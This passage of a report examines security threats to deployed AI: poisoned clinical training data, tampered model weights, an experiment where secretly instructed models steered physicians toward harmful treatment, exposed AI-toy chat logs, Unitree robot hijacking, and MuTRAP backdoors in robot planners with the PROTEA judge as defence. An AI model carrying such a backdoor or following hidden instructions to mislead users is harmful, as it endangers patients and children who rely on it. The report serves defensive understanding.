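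Poisoned data can also enter after the main training. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes attacks on instruction tuning, a stage in which a developer trains the model further on examples of instructions and responses. A small number of bad examples can change the model's behaviour. But these datasets are usually much smaller than those used in the main training, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own needs has a realistic chance of checking every example.

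A provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from and when the developer collected it. If the developer later learns that someone had tampered with a website, the record shows which models were trained on it and need retraining. G7 guidance on listing the components of AI systems includes dataset properties, according to Cyber Security News. But a provenance record can't show whether a page was true. If an attacker publishes a false article under a real account, the record will still list the article's source and collection date correctly.

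Developers can also screen the data for planted material, but the size of training datasets makes this hard. In a collection of a billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand would flag about a million harmless ones. The filter might miss the 250 poisoned documents, and any it caught would be mixed in with the harmless ones.

Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's answers instead. Their method uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical knowledge as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software compares the claims in an answer with these links and flags answers that don't fit. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall R, the share of harmful answers that the screen catches, with precision P, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

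F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 score of 0.857 give a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five is a false alarm. That share would rise in everyday use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. About one harmful answer in twelve would go unflagged and still reach the patient.

### Weights changed in storage or in memory

An attacker can also tamper with the finished model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered the open model GPT-J so that it spread misinformation on chosen subjects. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how easily someone might download it without knowing it had been altered.

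Signing a model's weights guards against this kind of tampering. For its published models, NVIDIA lists every file with its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and digitally signs the whole list. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and check the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate. The list includes configuration files as well as weights, so the check also detects altered settings.

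The signature protects the files, but a model answers questions from a copy of its weights in the computer's memory. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of an attack on that copy. Its report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes "an integrity gap" between the model that passed the checks and the one producing the answers.

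The researchers changed the weights remotely. The altered model then advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. In another example, it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. According to the Taiwanese report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the attack takes less than a minute and users would notice nothing. These individual answers show that the attack is possible, but not how reliably an attacker could steer the model or whether its other answers would stay normal enough to avoid suspicion.

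The attack requires deep access to the server. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must control either the data processing unit, through which an intruder can read and change the server's memory, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. Eclypsium's report discusses other routes, and *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target.

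These requirements rule out most jealous former partners, but not a government or a capable criminal group. BMCs have a poor security record. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and nine working exploits. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that the security company runZero had found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. Many may be in servers that have nothing to do with AI, but an operator who leaves a BMC exposed makes the hardest step of the attack much easier.

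NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios, and that strong memory-access protections block this route. 何 also reports Eclypsium's position that the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's reply is fair, since the demonstration worked only with protections off, but a patient can't know how someone else has configured the server. One such protection is the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of memory a connected device can reach. In 2026 two research teams took over entire computers through the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards. Their attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

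Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Eclypsium sells monitoring and protection for AI hardware and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). The best support for the findings is Kalaycı's report that two independent hardware security experts reviewed them at CNN's request and found them credible.

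NVIDIA also offers a new security platform that can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds, as Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents*. This is useful against an agent that starts deleting files, but altered medical advice, such as a polite recommendation to stay at home, may not look like misbehaviour.

Models on personal computers can also be vulnerable to tampering. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed a serious flaw in its NemoClaw software. Researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's machine, and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

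Attackers can also damage weights without writing to them directly. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that this works on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Osborne (2026) recounts in *AI's hidden attack surface* that changing a single bit could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

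Changing one bit can greatly change a weight because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for an exponent e, and the size of the number is roughly 2^(e − 15). A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, which is 01110 in binary. Changing the first of those bits gives 11110, or 30, which makes the weight 2^15, or 32,768. A number that large dominates the rest of the calculation.

University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* mentions that the vulnerability could affect the analysis of medical images in hospitals. Eclypsium's attack is more worrying for patients because the altered model keeps giving answers that sound sensible, whereas a model that is almost always wrong would attract attention.

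NVIDIA urged customers to protect against Rowhammer by turning on error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can detect and repair a single changed bit (The Hacker News, 2025). Error correction wouldn't stop an attacker with Eclypsium's level of access, because the hardware calculates matching correction bits whenever someone writes new weights through the normal route.

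To catch such changes, software can check the weights while the model is running. The security company Trend Micro recommends hashing them every 15 minutes and comparing the result with a known good value, according to Cyber Security News' *Cyber Attacks Against AI Infrastructure Are in The Rise*. This would find a lasting change within 15 minutes, but an attacker who needs less than a minute could alter the weights, wait for one patient's question and restore them before the next check. The check also has to cover the system prompt, which is in memory too, and run somewhere the attacker can't reach, because otherwise the attacker can make it return the expected value.

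Hardware attestation is a way to check what firmware and software a server started with. During startup, a protected chip hashes both and signs the hashes with a secret key. A hospital can compare the signed hashes with the expected values before sending any patient data. This can reveal altered firmware, but it doesn't detect changes made to the server's memory after the chip took its measurements.

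*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that in confidential computing, the processor isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server, including the server's administrators and connected devices, and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a unique key. NVIDIA's version for GPUs works only with similar protection in the main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

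This would make Eclypsium's attack much harder, but it has limits. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that feeds the processor old encrypted data in place of new. The old data still decrypts properly because it was once valid. The attacker needs control of the server and an extra device fitted to its memory, which would be difficult for someone breaking in over the internet but not for a dishonest technician in the data centre.

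### Where each control stops working

A signature confirms that the weights are the ones the developer released. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, the poisoned weights will still pass every later integrity check. Even an uncompromised model on a secure server will answer an altered question as if the patient had asked it.

| Control | Message altered in the browser | Poisoned training data | Weights replaced in storage | Weights altered in memory |
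|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | No, protects only the network | No | No | No |
| Trusted software on the user's device | Yes | No | No | No |
| Provenance records and data screening | No | Partly | No | No |
| Signed weights | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated checks of loaded weights | No | No | Yes, if the reference value is genuine | Partly |
| Hardware attestation | No | No | Only if it measures the weights | Partly, by exposing altered firmware |

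*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* therefore recommends several layers of protection for models in clinical use. A threat analysis can help a maker choose among them. Malicious browser code requires the least access but reaches only the patients whose devices it infects. Poisoned data can reach every user of a model, but the attacker may wait months for a result and may never get one. Changing weights in memory requires the most access but lets the attacker choose when to act and affect everyone who uses that server.

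### Checking the advice itself

The table leaves out checks on the finished answer, which can help whether the attacker targeted the prompt, the training data or the weights. The NYU screen, for example, might catch a recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy whether it came from a hidden instruction or an altered weight. The screen would have to run on a separate machine, since an intruder who can change the weights in a server's memory could also disable a filter there. It might miss the advice about chest pain, because "stay at home" doesn't make a false claim about a drug or a disease.

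*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors catch altered advice. The study gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field they all knew. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

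With the misleading instructions, the share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and the share of correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians did not clearly do better. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected that it was steering them.

The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, but an intruder who could edit a hospital's system prompt could do the same. The experiment is more recent than the Korean tests, and the model still argued for harmful treatment when instructed to. Lee and colleagues list the lack of clinician oversight as a limitation of their study, but the newer results suggest that oversight would have helped less than one might hope, at least against a model that argues for its advice throughout a conversation.

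Checks that don't depend on the conversation are more promising. A pharmacy's software can refuse to dispense thalidomide to a pregnant patient, even if a chatbot recommended it. Advice to stay at home is harder to stop because there is no prescription to check, and nobody else may hear of the advice until it is too late. An app could have a fixed rule to display the emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain, whatever the model replies. If the rule runs on the patient's phone, an intruder in the data centre can't switch it off, although malicious code on the phone could still hide the number.

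## AI toys and the exposure of children's conversations

Bondu and Miko sell toys that use language models to talk with young children. In early 2026, both companies left records of those conversations where strangers could access them over the internet.

### A staff console open to any Google account

Bondu makes a soft toy for children aged three to nine. In January 2026, a woman who had ordered two of them asked her neighbour, the security researcher Joseph Thacker, whether they were safe. Thacker asked a friend, Joel Margolis, to help, and about half an hour into the search Margolis found a web page with a Google login button. The page was the company's administration console, and anyone with a Google account could open it, though Thacker (2026) recalls in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that it looked like a page for parents.

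The console held transcripts of nearly every conversation children had with the toys, more than 50,000 in all, according to a letter that US Senator Maggie Hassan (2026) sent to the company. It also listed each child's name, birth date, relatives, likes and dislikes, the goals the parents had set and the name the child had given the toy. It showed each toy's location, based on its IP address, and whether the toy was awake. Anyone logged in could restart toys and update their firmware. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that the only missing chats were those that parents or staff had deleted.

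Margolis emailed Bondu's support address on Saturday 10 January, then had to find the chief executive on LinkedIn to get the problem noticed. Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after receiving the full report. Its engineers fixed the flaws by the next day and found a few similar ones. The company also hired a security firm, added monitoring and began setting up a programme to encourage outsiders to report flaws.

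Bondu reported "no evidence" that anyone else had gained access. Thacker describes a narrower check of the console's access logs, in which the company found only the two researchers. But the researchers had also found a flaw that exposed children's profiles through Bondu's API, the interface software uses to request Bondu's data. The console logs may not show whether anyone else had used the API. Hassan asked Bondu to explain the basis for its conclusion.

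### A toy's replies on public display

In December 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Miko with questions about its robots. After the company replied, their staff tested a Miko 3 by recording the data it exchanged with Miko's servers. They found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies since December. The Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) put the total at thousands of conversations, possibly tens of thousands, in a letter of 11 February 2026.

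The files contained only the toy's half of each conversation, but its replies often included names and details of the conversations, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* reports that NBC News examined the database and could follow conversations from the replies alone.

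Miko's chief executive, Sneh Vaswani, replied, "There has been no breach or leak of user data." Vaswani added that Miko doesn't store children's voice recordings and that no personal information was publicly accessible. NBC found no children's voices, which fits the claim about voice recordings. The claim about personal information is hard to reconcile with recordings that address children by name. Miko closed the database after receiving the senators' letter. Nobody has publicly reported misuse of the files, but the statement that 700WLW quotes includes no information about who had downloaded them.

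### Logging in and being authorised

Bondu relaunched its console "with authentication measures", according to Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026). But the old console already had authentication, because Google checked that each visitor owned the account they were using. It lacked authorisation. Nothing checked whether the account belonged to a Bondu employee, so the console let in anyone with a Google account.

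Bondu's API had a similar fault with individual records. Each child's profile had an ID, and the server would return the profile to someone who guessed the ID. A parent may read their own child's profile but not another child's, so the server has to check on every request both whether this type of user may perform the action and whether this particular user may access the record. Long random IDs make guessing harder, but they don't replace these checks because they can leak through a shared link or a log file.

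Miko's database required neither a login nor permission.

### How a leak could endanger a child

The argument that these leaks are a safety matter has four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. *The records reveal a child's fears, routines and attachments.* This is largely shown. Bondu's console listed preferences and family members, and the transcripts held whatever the child had confided. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review by an American non-profit, tested Bondu, Miko 3 and a third toy, Grem, and found that they build emotional bonds by design, for example by remembering earlier conversations. Nobody has published a count of how many transcripts mention a fear or a bedtime. The researchers looked only at what they needed to prove the flaw.
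2. *Strangers can get the records.* This is shown in both cases.
3. *A stranger can use them to approach or manipulate the child.* This is inferred. Hassan quotes one researcher's warning that the information "lets someone lure a child into a really dangerous situation", and adds that identity thieves target children because the fraud may go unnoticed until adulthood. Neither danger has been traced to these leaks.
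4. *An outsider with write access could speak through the toy.* This is also inferred for Bondu, and one part of the evidence counts against it. Thacker found no way to change the toy's output during a live session or to listen through its microphone.

An attacker may have had slower ways to speak through the toy. Someone who could send firmware updates might have replaced the toy's software, unless it accepted only updates signed by Bondu. The model received the child's profile and earlier conversations along with its prompt, so anyone able to edit those could have influenced what the toy later told the child. Thacker doesn't report trying either method.

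Tests of other toys also support the fourth premise. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, hired the security consultancy 7ASecurity to try to hack ten connected toys. Mozilla chose toys that were popular worldwide and had features typical of the market. They included the Miko Mini and another small robot, two children's smartwatches, an Amazon tablet, an audio player, and simpler products such as a paper aeroplane controlled by phone. 7ASecurity found "widespread security and privacy weaknesses" and concluded that people could misuse many such toys to spy on families, expose sensitive data or manipulate what children hear and see.

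The consultants attacked the products, so this work was closer to a test, though Mozilla calls it an audit. The results are good evidence that outsiders can alter what some toys on the market play or display. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate for AI toys, because most of the ten products aren't conversational companions and the ten are bestsellers rather than a random sample.

Parents don't usually post online what a child tells a toy at bedtime, even if they post the child's name and birthday. Common Sense Media warns that children of five and under can't reliably distinguish an AI from a real person, so they would struggle to notice a stranger's words coming from a familiar toy. The Bondu flaw would rate high for feasibility in a threat analysis because an attacker needed only a free Google account. The possible harm is severe enough that a maker should act on these inferences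 without waiting for a child to be harmed.

### Controls, from most to least effective

A company's best protection is to collect less data and delete it sooner, since deleted records can't be stolen. The number of records exposed is roughly the number created each day multiplied by the number of days the company keeps them. Miko's database went back at least 42 days, from the end of December to 11 February, although a toy no longer needs an audio reply after playing it. Deleting each file after one day would have cut the exposure by more than 97%. Bondu deleted audio recordings after a set period but kept the transcripts.

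A toy that deletes all its data can't continue yesterday's story, but some parents would accept that. In a poll that Common Sense Media cites, 42% wanted AI toys to save no data at all, and 19% would accept storage only on the device. A toy could keep a few facts in its own memory, such as the name of a favourite dinosaur, without sending the maker anything to store. The maker also has to check that its privacy settings work. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that a toy tested in 2026 by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, took photographs even with a setting switched on to prevent it.

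Separate accounts limit how much a single mistake can expose. Parents, support workers and the engineers who update firmware do different jobs, so they need accounts with different permissions. Bondu's console could be used both to read children's chats and to change the software in their toys. A company can also issue staff accounts itself, require a physical security key to use them and keep the staff console off the public internet.

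The server then has to authorise every request and refuse any that no rule allows. Testing this takes little work. A tester creates accounts for two families, logs in as one and asks for the other's records, then tries to open the staff pages from a customer's account. These tests would probably have exposed both of Bondu's flaws before any toys were sold. Miko could have given each audio file a link that worked only for the toy that requested it, and only for a few minutes.

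Encryption would have done little in either case, because a server decrypts data for anyone it treats as authorised. If a permission check is missing, that can include people who should not have access. Bondu may well have had the encryption and secure authentication it advertised on its website. Encryption is still useful if someone steals a backup disk.

Companies also need to restrict their own staff's access to children's conversations. Bondu's website said access was limited to "authorized core team members", but Thacker found that the whole team had access because they shared customer support work. Someone who helps a parent reconnect a toy doesn't need to read the child's conversations, and the software can hide them until the parent agrees. Companies also need to limit the data that suppliers receive and keep. Bondu used models from OpenAI and Google, and R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella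 that a toy may send conversations to the AI company as well as the toy maker, and possibly to others. The maker can remove names and birth dates before sending anything, and require suppliers by contract to delete what they receive.

Logs and alerts come last because they help only after an intruder has gained access. They can still greatly shorten an intrusion, for example by alerting staff when a new account opens hundreds of children's profiles. The logs have to cover the API and file storage as well as the console, or the company can't confidently tell families that nobody took their data.

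### What European law requires

Since 1 August 2025, security rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive have required makers of wireless toys to build in safeguards for personal data. Toys that handle personal data come under the second part of the harmonised standard EN 18031, which includes requirements for access control, secure updates, logging and deletion. A maker that follows the standard can normally assess its own product. But the European Commission withheld the presumption of compliance from products that let users skip setting a password and from toys whose access controls don't ensure parental control, so these need an outside assessment.

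The directive regulates the equipment but not everything on the maker's servers, so a toy could meet EN 18031 even if the company's staff console were open to anyone on the internet.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, has a wider scope. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, along with any remote data processing by the maker that the product needs to perform one of its functions. This includes the online service that produces a toy's replies. It is less clear whether the Act covers a staff console, because the toy might be able to talk without one.

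Under the Act, makers must assess cybersecurity risks and release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must prevent unauthorised access, protect stored and transmitted data, and process only the data the product needs. They must also provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. They must publish a contact address for reporting flaws, so that people like Margolis do not have to search LinkedIn for one. If the EU AI Act classes a product as high-risk, meeting these requirements can also satisfy that law's cybersecurity duty.

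The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts internet-connected toys that speak, film or track location in class I of its "important" products. Makers may assess these toys themselves only if they fully apply a harmonised standard or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the product or the maker's quality system.

One duty already applies, including to toys sold earlier. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report. A flaw like Bondu's might not trigger the duty to report vulnerabilities, because "actively exploited" means a malicious actor has used the flaw, and Thacker and Margolis were trying to help. Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever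 is higher, don't apply until December 2027.

The EU Toy Safety Regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 1 August 2030. It will require makers to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess digital toys before sale. The 2009 directive it replaces deals mainly with physical hazards, such as choking, burns and toxic chemicals.

### What American law requires

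The main federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers online services that collect personal information from children under 13. Companies must explain what they collect, get a parent's verifiable consent and let parents review and delete the data. They must also take reasonable security measures and keep the data only as long as they need it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule to require a written security programme and retention policy, and to treat biometric identifiers as personal information. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Both toy exposures happened before that deadline, but the duty to take reasonable security measures already applied.

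It is unclear whether the recordings Miko exposed count as personal information under COPPA's rule. The rule covers recordings of a child's voice, but Miko exposed only recordings of the toy's voice. The rule also covers a first and last name together, but a toy robot is more likely to use a child's first name alone. The answer may therefore depend on whether the recordings could be linked to a particular device or account.

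Miko also holds a certificate from kidSAFE, one of the private programmes that the FTC has approved to check compliance with COPPA. In their February letter, the senators asked what testing kidSAFE had done on Miko's devices before certifying them. Miko still cited the certificate in December 2026, along with PIRG's finding that its safety guardrails were the most consistent. Those guardrails govern what the robot tells a child, so a company can have good ones and still leave the robot's recordings publicly accessible.

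The FTC has enforced COPPA against toy makers. VTech paid $650,000 in 2018 after a hacker stole children's data, and in 2025 the robot maker Apitor settled charges that it had let a third party collect children's locations without parental consent. In a larger case involving social media, TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million over claims that it had illegally collected children's data, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. On 21 September a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

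In a letter published in March 2026, senators urged the FTC to investigate AI toy companies for possible privacy failures and deceptive practices (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026). Neither Bondu nor Miko is known to have received a public penalty over the exposures.

California's four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain AI chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban on toys for children aged 12 and under starts on 22 February 2027 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Cluley in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*. One version of the New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, also calls for an official report covering how makers prevent and respond to data breaches. By 3 December Amazon had removed toys made by Miko and several other brands, and it now requires sellers of AI toys to get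 approval in advance. The campaign group Fairplay, quoted by Giella, complains that the approval process remains unclear.

These bans cover manufacture and sale, so they will keep new toys out of shops. But a toy that a family in New York buys this Christmas can keep sending a child's conversations to its maker after the ban begins.

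## Humanoid and four-legged robots taken over by strangers

A stranger who controls a humanoid robot can knock a child over, as well as frighten the child the way a stranger speaking through a toy can. The Chinese company Unitree sells humanoid and four-legged robots at prices that universities, small businesses and security researchers can afford, so researchers have studied them closely.

### From UniPwn to UniBLEed

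On 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a way for anyone within Bluetooth range to take complete control of Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. A new owner uses Bluetooth to send the robot the details of the Wi-Fi network it should join. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that the robot accepted these messages from anyone who encrypted them with the right keys. But Unitree had built the keys into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. The robot also failed to check the Wi-Fi details before using them, so an attacker could make it run commands with full administrator rights. All four models share firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity agency's list of known flaws.

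Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the flaw had become public, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. They also found that the robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator.

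In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a later talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, Qu, Xu and Xiao described a fault in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. In February, Laflamme (2026) published two flaws in the Go2, CVE-2026-27509 and CVE-2026-27510, in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*.

On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack that takes over the computer controlling the movements of a Unitree G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. The robot accepted the first setup messages over Bluetooth without pairing. It would also give anyone nearby its key in an encrypted package that only Unitree's cloud service could open. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the service opened the package for any logged-in Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned the robot.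 Bondu's staff console also authenticated users without checking their authorisation. With the robot's key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi setup and exploit a memory error there.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classes this flaw as missing authentication and rates its severity 7.7 out of 10. A separate flaw, rated 8.7 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), gave the same control to an attacker on the robot's local network. It combined an unauthenticated connection, a fixed key that any program on the robot could read, and a poorly checked file upload in the robot's chatbot.

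Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check to its cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid a $5,000 reward. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed firmware version with a fix. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that on 1 September Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which is said to block the attack, but that Laflamme hasn't checked this. Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the two flaws.

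The cloud fix may also have come too late for some robots. According to The Hacker News, the Bluetooth attack was still possible in August for someone who already had the robot's key. Unless Unitree has changed the keys, anyone who collected them before the fix could still use them on robots with old firmware. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 and no known attacks.

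None of these accounts describes an injury. Laflamme warned that an intruder could disable a G1's collision detection, and that the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), could then seriously hurt a child by running into them. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a staged attack in Shanghai in late 2025 in which a hijacked G1 hit a mannequin over the head. This secondhand account is weak evidence for the details, but full control of a robot's motors would allow such a blow.

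### How one robot could infect another

A Unitree robot has the Bluetooth radio and computer needed to attack other Unitree robots. A robot hijacked through UniPwn could search for others nearby, use the published keys on them and install the same malicious program. It needed no internet connection or further human help. UniBLEed could also spread between robots, but an infected robot first had to get each new target's key from Unitree's cloud. The ownership check now prevents this spread.

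Whether an infection spreads widely depends on R, the average number of robots that each infected robot goes on to infect:

R = c × v × s

Here c is the number of other robots within range, v is the share of them that are vulnerable, and s is the chance that an attack works. Suppose each robot in a warehouse has four others within range and attacks work 90% of the time. If half the robots are vulnerable, R is 1.8 and the infection grows. If only a fifth are vulnerable, R is 0.72 and the infection dies out. An owner can therefore prevent a large outbreak without updating every robot, though those not updated are still open to a direct attack.

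Laflamme tested the spread on only two G1 robots in one room. The test showed that one robot can infect another, but it didn't measure R, the average number of robots each infected robot would infect, in a real building. Bluetooth's short range would protect a robot that stays at home, but robots that walk between buildings would meet more targets.

An infection could also be hard to remove. Makris warned that an attacker could secretly disable firmware updates, which would prevent the manufacturer's fix from reaching infected robots.

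### How common such flaws are

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the first analysis covered records up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed flaws, attackers could exploit 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware.

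The database has 255 records of vulnerabilities specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could have serious physical effects, but stresses that this figure comes from its own analysis and doesn't count proven attacks.

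These shares cover only published flaws and may differ from the shares among all robot flaws. Researchers look for flaws in robots they can buy, and remote attacks make better conference talks than attacks that require physical access. Where no fix is recorded, the maker may have repaired the flaw without announcing it, but an owner who can't find out has to treat it as unfixed. VicOne, a security firm that helped build the database and whose researchers organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, also benefits if people worry about robots.

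### Attacks on the AI that plans the robot's actions

UniPwn and UniBLEed bypassed the robot's AI. Other attacks leave the robot's software intact and make its AI choose harmful actions.

Some robots use a language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. The model usually runs on a central server, and the robot's supplier adapts it by training a soft prompt, a small set of numbers added to each request. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in the soft prompt alone. They assumed an attacker who trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data but can't alter the central model or the robot. When a request contains a trigger word, the model produces a harmful plan that the attacker chose in advance.

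They tested seven open models, each with two triggers, and report attack success rates between 97.3% and 100%. This measure counts harmful steps, so a plan can score without being complete:

success rate = harmful steps produced / (m × n)

Here m is the number of steps in the harmful plan and n is the number of requests with a trigger. The main test used a three-step plan: finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand. A planner that always stopped after picking up the knife would still score 67%. The published rates are too high for such partial plans to matter much. At 97.3%, only 2.7% of the steps were missing, so even if each missing step came from a different plan, at least 91.9% of the plans contained all three steps.

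Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. Without a trigger, the attacked planners almost never produced the harmful steps, and they completed household tasks in a simulator about as often as clean planners. Testers could try adding unusual words to requests. When the researchers gave a model ten triggers picked by hand, a word that wasn't a trigger set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With ten triggers chosen by their own method, this happened at most 2.5% of the time. A tester who tried hundreds of unusual words might still find the backdoor, but a quick check could easily miss it.

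The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand. The attack works only if someone gets the trigger into a request, by speaking to the robot or altering the text it receives. The tested models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and handled only household tasks.

Four of the same researchers built a defence that checks each plan before the robot carries it out. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge. The system first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then checks one step at a time, and after each safe step the system updates its record of where things are and what they contain. This record matters because harm can build up over several steps. Pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup and serving coffee in it may each look harmless if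 the judge has no record of the earlier steps.

To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour from a list of 91 examples. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. High recall means few harmful plans are missed, and high precision means few false alarms.

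| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

The step-by-step method made these three judges worse. With Grok-3-mini, almost a third of the alarms were false, because the judge treated innocent actions, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious. PROTEA helped three weaker judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, which caught only 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% of the harmful plans when they read the whole plan at once. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model. All six judges are now old, and current models may do better with either method.

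The results don't show that PROTEA would stop MuTRAP. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves and never ran PROTEA on the output of a backdoored planner. Their six categories of harm, which include fire, poisoning and the loss of important items, also leave out direct violence such as cutting a hand. Such violence is probably easier for a judge to detect than contaminated coffee, but nobody has tested this.

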